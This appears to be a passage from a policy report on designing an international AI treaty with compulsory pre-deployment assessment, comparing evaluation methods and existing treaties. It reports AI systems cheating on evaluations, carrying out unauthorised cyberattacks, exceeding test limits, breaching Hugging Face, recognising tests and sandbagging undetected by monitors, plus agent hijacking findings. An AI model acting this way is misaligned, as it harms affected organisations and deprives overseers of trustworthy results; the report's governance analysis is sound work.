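A capability threshold avoids much of this because it applies to the finished system, however the developer built it. The United States has started to use one. President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

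In August the White House announced that its AI framework was ready but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered. States could not run a treaty with a secret test for coverage. If only American officials had seen the test, a French developer could not tell whether it owed an assessment, and the French government could not check whether those officials applied the test fairly to American companies.

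The tests should stay secret, with good reason, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass or fail them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes borrowing an approach from export controls, where governments have long published the encryption strength or chip performance at which a product needs review while keeping their assessment methods classified. For AI, they could publish a list of abilities that trigger a review, such as automated hacking, and keep the test questions secret.

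The larger difficulty is that somebody has to test a system to find out whether the treaty requires testing. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, although developers can test partly trained versions. A developer that wants to avoid the duty can also make the model do badly by giving it poor tools or too little time. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's proposal to use compute as an "initial filter". Every model above a modest compute threshold would undergo tests, and the results would determine which further obligations apply. Drafters would still need to add a duty to report a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous.

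### The size of the developer

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends regulating companies rather than individual models, because the idea of a single, finished model may soon be out of date. A treaty could cover any organisation that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Accountants can measure that spending, and an organisation would know whether it is covered before it starts its next model. The treaty would then apply to everything the organisation builds, including distilled models and systems it never sells.

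A company could stay under a spending limit by recording chip rental as an ordinary business cost. It could also move its research into a subsidiary, so the treaty would have to add together the spending of all firms under common control. Military laboratories may publish no accounts, and the same budget pays for more engineers in Bangalore than in San Francisco. The most serious gap is that no sensible spending limit would cover a small firm with a dangerous fine-tuned model. Company size seems more useful as an addition to a compute threshold than as a substitute for one.

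### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

If the number is in the main text of a treaty, changing it usually requires a new round of ratifications. Drafters can put it in a technical annex with a quicker procedure, or leave it out altogether. *If Anyone Builds It* compares leaving it out to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

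Shipping law has for decades used a quicker procedure, called tacit acceptance. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments count as accepted after a fixed period, normally at least a year, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. They take effect six months later, except for the states that objected. This would be slow for AI, because over those 18 months a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3^1.5, or about five, and a sixfold yearly gain would reduce it by a factor of nearly fifteen. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

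The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is faster and stricter. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled. The change normally binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. For emergencies, drafters could add a temporary power like the one MIRI's web draft gives the agency's director.

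Under all these procedures, states accept obligations that they have not yet seen. A parliament would approve the treaty once. Years later, a new threshold could bring another twenty companies under a duty backed by criminal penalties, without a vote in that parliament. Tacit acceptance at least allows a government to object, but an objection would put the states that accept the change at a disadvantage. If Canada moved to 10²⁴ FLOP while Japan stayed at 10²⁵, a developer planning a training run between the two would have a reason to go to Japan. Under the Montreal rule, a government that disagreed would have to comply or leave the treaty.

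Drafters could make it easier for states to accept losing control over the number by setting a range within which it may move and exempting training runs that had already begun. They could also write a yearly reduction into the treaty, so that states consented to the whole schedule at the start, but the estimates of progress in the table are so far apart that drafters would be guessing how large the reduction should be.

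### Before training, internal use or release

The legal meaning of "deploy" can be broader than the ordinary one, which is to make a system available to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined how legal texts use the word and found that in most cases it could cover more than a public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change the company's code or start training runs, which the public version of the same model cannot do.

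California's and New York's AI laws mention internal use explicitly, but Kwon and Casper point out that key terms such as "extensively" are undefined. Under a federal bill introduced in 2025, enforcement would apply only to external release.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that assessment should not wait until release. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing, then gave itself wider access and moved through the internal network, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later said that the models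 were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and that an "internal-only research model" was mainly responsible. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two similar cases. Anthropic's systems reached other organisations' computers during evaluations after a configuration error gave them internet access. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. All three incidents occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a duty that began only at release would have applied too late.

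But a duty to test before internal use might not have prevented them either, because the harm happened during the tests. The treaty would have to regulate how developers test as well as when. For example, before a covered model first runs with tools or a network connection, somebody could check that the test environment is sealed and that staff will notice if an agent escapes.

The duty could begin even earlier, before training. At that stage assessors can examine only the plan, the compute estimate and the security of the site, but advance notice still has some value to other governments. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an American-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which would let both countries continue while reducing the risk of surprise. Such an agreement would appeal less to a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first.

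### The cost of starting early

Developers would have reasonable objections to an early start. Biometric Update notes that broad requirements before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. It reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would instead reserve the extra duties for models that combine serious hacking ability with foreseeable exposure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any intervention should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm.

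Requiring assessment before internal use would make the problem of delay worse, because companies modify their own systems continuously. If a company updated its internal model every month and each version needed a 30-day review, its staff would always be working with an old one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American proposal for compulsory evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer may go ahead. It concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. Covering internal use would also give that agency many more systems to examine.

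A treaty could limit the burden by requiring only notice before training and a check of the test environment before the first risky tests. It would require a fuller assessment before wide internal use, and another before release if the system had changed materially. The treaty would need to define a material change, perhaps as a set amount of further training or access to new tools. Otherwise, companies would decide for themselves when to report one. Drafters may also want to exempt research, but a broad exemption could cover the model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

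## What would an assessment have to show, and can today's tests show it?

A treaty could require a developer to have its system tested, to disclose the results, or to keep the system out of use unless it meets a set standard. Each of these duties requires something different from the tests.

A developer breaches a duty to test by skipping the tests, so a prosecutor would mainly need the company's records. The treaty would have to say which tests to run and how thoroughly. Otherwise a company could comply by asking its model a few easy questions. Under a duty to disclose, the offence is withholding or falsifying results. A company could report that its system can hack into banks, release it anyway, and still comply in full. Only a pass mark would prevent that release, but it requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. If an executive could go to prison for crossing that line,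 a court would want proof that the tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

### Access and effort

The assessor first needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the assessor sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. With white-box access, the assessor can examine everything and retrain the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and outsiders often get only black-box access. They also get little time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet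 4.5, whereas the longest assessments the paper describes take more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access where a deployment decision depends on the results, as it would under any treaty with a pass mark. An assessor with that much access could steal the model or use an unrestricted version to attack somebody. They think that controls from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably contain the risk. That seems right for a domestic auditor, but a developer in California might doubt that those controls are enough for a team that includes Chinese officials.

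The assessor then has to draw out the model's full abilities, a step evaluators call elicitation. Refusals, poor tools and short attempts can all lower a score, so testers switch off refusals, supply software tools and let the model work for a long time. The treaty would have to set a minimum level of effort for elicitation.

### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is the easiest danger to test, because a computer can check whether the attack worked. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for the model to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in spring 2026. AISI estimates that the range would take a human 20 hours. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its performance was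 still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is a bigger problem for a legal test, because a certificate that Mythos could not complete the range would have been out of date within weeks.

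AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

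The effort rule can change an assessment's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. An assessor who stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded 12 failures and found no danger.

The tests had several limitations. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security staff responded to the attacks. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular, a private testing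 company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved none of the company's "Elite" challenges, the hardest in a suite that uses current commercial software and hardware.

The Zero Energy result is excellent evidence where the duty is to disclose. If it decided whether OpenAI could sell the model, the company's lawyers would contest it, starting with the router error.

### Tests for biological weapons and autonomy

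Nobody can test directly whether a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon, so assessors use substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on four sets of laboratory questions. OpenAI set the threshold for three of them at about the score of an expert who outperforms 80% of their peers, and for the tacit-knowledge questions it used the experts' consensus score. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates the score the model would have received if every refusal had counted as a correct answer.

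| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On tacit knowledge, the model is above or below the threshold depending on how OpenAI treats refusals. OpenAI took the cautious reading, counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and applied its safeguards for models that could help novices create known threats. It says laboratory studies with real people might change this conclusion. Those studies would be better evidence, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that realistic tests are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants, and can create security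 risks.

Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering the biology questions correctly does not prove that a model is dangerous, since that is much easier than laboratory work. A failed test is good evidence of safety only if the assessor has drawn out everything the model can do.

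Scoring makes an even larger difference in tests of autonomy. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

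- With cheating marked as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours).
- With the cheating attempts discarded, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- With cheating counted as success, it exceeded 270 hours.

If a treaty forbade deploying systems with a horizon above 50 hours, the same model would pass under METR's usual scoring and fail under the other two methods. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based that judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

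GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that has tried to cheat. AISI ran its hacking tests 475 times on each of five models, and all five tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it afterwards helped little, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI staff read the records of each test before publishing a capability result, which is slow for an assessor who has only a week.

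Standard tests hardly cover some abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Specialist tests exist, including one for self-replication that AISI published in 2025. But a treaty that only required developers to run the usual benchmarks would miss some of the dangers that most worry its supporters.

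### When the model knows it is a test

An assessor needs to know what a system tends to do without permission, as well as what it is able to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise and watched for attacks on software outside the exercise's scope. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and took that as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, the model still occasionally attacked.

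OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. When it simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI used ordinary work while AISI built a scenario in which, judging by earlier incidents, a model might misbehave. A pass mark would have favoured the newer model if it were based on OpenAI's test and the older model if it were based on AISI's.

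Suppose an assessor avoids these disputes by running a system 300 times in independent trials, and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 1% of runs, which allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Showing a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing one of no more than 1 in a million would take about three million. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, these tests would cost about $5 million and $500 million.

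Even these bounds assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests lasted. Running more laboratory tests would only have produced more clean results. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but an AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

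In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. After the training, however, the models more often reasoned that they were being tested. When the researchers varied the amount of this reasoning, they found that more of it led to fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and the researchers could not say how much.

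AISI names the same problem as the main limitation of its test for unauthorised attacks, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide that it was doing so, and concluded that its monitors would probably not catch such behaviour reliably. This doesn't show that the model would underperform without being told to, but it does make a low score weaker evidence than Righetti's argument suggests.

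METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because such obvious misconduct suggested that OpenAI would also catch anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. An assessor applying a pass mark would still have to treat the later model's record as better.

### Safeguards, the safety case and the decision

The leading models can already do dangerous things, so much of an assessment tests the safeguards that stop users from making them do so. Assessors try to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The testers first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, and a less persistent team would have reported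 that the product was secure. These testers went on to combine the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

Good safeguards also fail sometimes. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it through instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about 2,100 of every million attempts would still succeed.

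The developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The simplest argument is inability: the system could not cause serious harm even if somebody tried to misuse it. After Zero Energy, the developer of a leading model can hardly make that argument about hacking. It has to show instead that safeguards will hold, or that only trusted customers will have access. The assessor has to look for the weakest step in the argument.

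The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, proposes requiring developers to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying models above set capability thresholds. States could require independent experts to approve it. The signatories consider testing alone too coarse to guarantee safety and want a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

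British law requires offshore oil and gas operators to have a safety case accepted by the regulator before running an installation, a rule introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Inspectors can draw on decades of records of failures involving steel, gas and valves. AI assessors have no comparable record, and scientists disagree about what would convince them. The treaty would therefore have to say who decides and how sure they must be, and give the developer written reasons and a right of appeal. A decision could come with conditions, such as releasing a system only to vetted customers at first.

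No approval could be permanent. Further training can change a model, as the second version of Mythos Preview showed, and better tools or more computation can make the same model more capable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and by 29 September had added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An assessor who had approved Astra for answering questions and writing code would have to reassess it for a product that acts without waiting for a request. Approval could also lapse after a fixed period or a serious incident. Verification would have to establish whether customers receive the approved model.

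### Choosing the assessor

The developer knows its system best and has complete access to it, but it profits from the release. It can still publish unfavorable findings, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A treaty could not count on every company to do the same, particularly if publishing such a finding could prevent a launch.

Private auditors are more independent, within the limits of their contracts. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR also warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A licensing law could remove that right and require auditors to send their findings to the national authority. Somebody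 other than the developer would also need to choose or pay the auditors, because a strict auditor might otherwise lose its customers.

National institutes don't depend on developers for income, though they answer to governments that may favour domestic companies. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. However, developers give it access voluntarily, and it ran out of time to finish testing how well monitors can oversee GPT-6 Astra.

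Other states would find an international team the most credible, but no such team has a legal right to enter a developer's laboratory. The British and American institutes have come closest, jointly testing OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and assessing the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Weak, since it profits from release | Knows the system best |
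| Licensed auditor | Set by contract or statute | Depends on who pays and who can block publication | High, but in few organisations |
| National institute | Voluntary today, and often brief | Separate from the company but not from its own government | Strong in Britain and the United States, uneven elsewhere |
| International team | No legal right of entry today | Most credible to other states | Would need staff from national institutes |

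The assessor must also avoid causing harm. In 2026 AISI stopped a set of cyber tests after finding that agents had gone beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some were aimed at real people and organisations. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A newer, less experienced institute might not have noticed as quickly, so the treaty should require assessors to prove that their test environments are secure. For now, the most practical arrangement is probably for an experienced national institute to run the tests and a second country's institute to repeat some of them.

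### Warnings and false assurance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Supporters of compulsory assessment can accept this, because a test that misses some dangers still catches others, and a developer can act on what it finds. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reported that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because existing protections might not be enough for future models. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly argues that open-ended tests in realistic settings can give governments early warning even when the results are hard to score. Written results would also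 help a prosecutor show that an executive knew about a danger and released the system anyway.

But passing an assessment can also cause harm. A hospital might give an approved agent access to patient records that it would have denied an untested one. A developer could present its certificate in court if it were sued. The Singapore consensus also warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst risks, so a pass mark would be likely to let through systems that are too dangerous.

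Drafters can reduce this danger by treating good and bad results differently. If testers demonstrate a dangerous ability, restrictions could apply at once. If they find none, the certificate would state what they tried and for how long, without calling the system safe. The developer would remain liable for harm and would still have to make its safety case before deployment. Developers would dislike this rule because clean test results would no longer guarantee a launch date.

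## Which existing treaties already require assessment before action?

Several treaties already require states to examine an activity before it goes ahead. They cover weapons, nuclear plants, factories near borders, modified crops, the high seas and aircraft. Most of them leave the final decision to the state in charge of the activity.

A treaty can require a state to assess what an activity might do without giving anyone the power to forbid it. Under such a treaty, a government can learn that a planned dam will flood its neighbour's fields and build the dam anyway, unless some other rule forbids the harm. If a treaty does create a power to forbid, that power may belong to the state planning the activity, another state or an international body.

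### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. This duty begins well before anyone uses the weapon, and an AI treaty might similarly cover a model before its release.

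The state reviews its own weapons, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry. The article does not specify how to conduct the reviews, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in its guide to them. Other parties may ask whether a state has a procedure, but the state doesn't have to publish a review or send it to anyone. If the lawyers conclude that a weapon would always be unlawful, the state may not use it, because the underlying prohibition already binds the state.

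Few states are known to comply. Gilles Giacca of the ICRC counts 174 parties to the protocol and says that 15 to 20 states are known to conduct their own reviews, or about one in ten. His examples include the United States, which never ratified the protocol, so the share among the parties is slightly lower. Many other states rely on information from the manufacturer and on reviews by other governments. States have no duty to report their reviews, so some may also be conducting them in secret.

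The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) sent governments a questionnaire and described the review procedures of New Zealand, the United States and seven European countries. Sweden and the United States had set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, so the protocol had little to do with their creation.

An AI treaty without compulsory reports could easily have the same result. Countries with a capable testing institute would assess systems, and the rest would accept the developer's word or another government's results. States have also not agreed on a list of forbidden AI capabilities, so assessors would have no equivalent of the ban on lasers designed to blind people, which a weapons lawyer can use to judge a new laser.

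### Nuclear plants and peer review

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires reporting as well as assessment. Article 14 requires "comprehensive and systematic safety assessments" before a nuclear plant is built and commissioned, and throughout its life. The operator normally prepares the assessment, and the national regulator reviews it. Article 7 also obliges each state to prohibit operating a plant without a licence.

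The treaty requires a licensing system, but each state licenses its own plants through whichever body it has authorised to do so, according to the treaty text published by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit). If a nuclear plant can't meet safety standards, the government should plan to close it as soon as practical. According to NTI's summary, the government may consider the country's energy needs and the social and economic effects when it chooses the date.

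Other governments see a national report rather than the full assessment of each plant. Article 5, reproduced in Global Health Rights' *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), requires each party to submit a report before each review meeting, normally every three years, on the measures it has taken. Governments send one another written questions about the reports and discuss the answers in private. They can't overrule another country's regulator, though they can embarrass a careless one.

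Most parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety submit reports, but this does not ensure that their plants are safe. Japan was a party when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Article 8 requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, but after four review meetings Japan's nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

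After the accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have set stricter design goals for new plants and applied them to improvements at existing ones. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar argument over models already in use, because developers would object to new standards for products they had already sold.

### Harm across borders

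The Espoo Convention of 1991, in force since 1997, gives neighbouring countries a say. If a listed project, such as a refinery or power station, is likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border, the country hosting it must ensure that an assessment takes place "prior to a decision to authorize or undertake" the project. It must then:

1. notify the countries likely to suffer harm and send them the assessment documents,
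2. give their public a chance to comment and consult their governments,
3. take due account of the results and send them its final decision with reasons.

The neighbours can't veto the project, but if they think the host has wrongly failed to notify them, they can ask a commission of experts to decide whether significant harm is likely. Romania did so in 2004 over a Ukrainian shipping canal in the Danube delta, and two years later the commission unanimously agreed with Romania. An AI treaty could use the same method when other states dispute a government's claim that a company's model falls below the threshold.

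Belarus's nuclear plant at Ostrovets, close to the Lithuanian border, shows that a finding of breach may change little. Lithuania complained in 2011, and in February 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention found that Belarus had breached it by failing to justify its choice of site properly. The plant began producing electricity in November 2020.

States outside Espoo have a more general version of the duty. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled on Uruguay's approval of two mills beside a river it shares with Argentina. Neither country had joined Espoo, but the Court held that assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" when a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The Court left each state to decide in its own law what the assessment should contain.

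The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules of a 1975 treaty with Argentina by approving pulp mills without first informing the joint river commission. Uruguay also had to wait while the two countries negotiated, but could build once the negotiating period was over. Argentina did not prove that the one mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution. The Court considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy and let the mill keep running.

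In 2015 the International Court of Justice extended the general duty to assess beyond industrial activities, in a case about a Costa Rican road along the Nicaraguan border. It would be a considerable stretch to argue that states must therefore already assess AI systems that could cause damage abroad, because the Court developed the rule for physical projects that damage a neighbour's environment. Even where the rule applies, a government that ignored it could finish the project before any judgment.

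The High Seas Treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, contains a newer and more detailed version of these rules. It covers activities that could damage the ocean beyond any country's waters. A state must screen any activity under its jurisdiction or control that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect", or whose effects are unknown or poorly understood. It must then carry out a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes.

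Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow this sequence with little change. It resembles Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as an initial filter before more demanding tests, except that under this sequence poor understanding is itself a reason to look more closely. A model trained by an unfamiliar method could need screening even if it used little compute.

If a state decides that a full assessment is unnecessary, it must publish the relevant information. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views, and the treaty's scientific body may make recommendations. Before it authorises the activity, the state must conclude that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm. But the state remains "responsible for determining if [the activity] may proceed", so it judges its own efforts. The treaty is too new to have a useful compliance record.

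### When another state can refuse

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, lets a country forbid imports of living modified organisms, such as seeds whose genes scientists have altered. Before an exporter first ships modified maize seed for planting, for example, the importing country must receive notice and ensure that somebody assesses the risks. It can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it.

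The importing country has 270 days to decide, and its failure to answer "shall not imply its consent". This is a permit rule like those described for the draft AI treaties. The country may also refuse a shipment while scientists are uncertain how much harm it could do.

The consent procedure doesn't apply to organisms kept in laboratory containment or to modified grain shipped for food, animal feed or processing, and this grain makes up most of the trade. The United States, a leading producer of modified crops, never joined. By 2016, only about half of the parties had fully put the necessary domestic measures in place.

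An importing country can only refuse entry. Kenya can turn away Brazilian seed but can't stop Brazilian farmers from planting it at home. Requiring the importer's consent might work for a commercial AI service, since a government can bar a company from selling in its market, as LaForge and Orr suggest. It would fail for a model whose weights the developer has published, because there is no shipment to stop. It also wouldn't protect a country from an attack launched from abroad.

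Aviation has the best-developed system. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every aircraft on international flights needs a certificate of airworthiness "issued or rendered valid by the State in which it is registered". Manufacturers test their designs and national authorities certify them. Other states must recognise a certificate if it was issued under requirements that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and may refuse it otherwise.

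Since 1999 ICAO has audited national aviation authorities to check whether each country has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise aviation. Some AI scholars propose certifying countries in a similar way, instead of certifying individual models. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but other states act on its findings, and no other treaty in this group has produced such strong pressure. After its auditors found serious faults in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

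Recognizing another country's certificates also carries risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. European regulators, who would previously have relied heavily on the FAA, carried out their own review before allowing the aircraft to fly again. Scholefield and colleagues expect AI safety institutes to accept one another's results, but the MAX crashes are a strong reason to let a second institute repeat the most important tests.

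### When an international body can refuse

Deep-seabed mining is one of the few activities for which private companies need permission from an international organisation. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a sponsoring government and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority requires environmental information from the applicant and can reject its mining plan.

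States could accept this partly because none of them owned the area. Even so, the United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under an American statute, bypassing the Authority. Members would have to concede more to an international AI body, because it would supervise laboratories on their own territory.

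### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The treaty closest in subject is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Article 16 requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must consider how severe and how likely the harm is, keep records, monitor systems and repeat the assessment as circumstances change.

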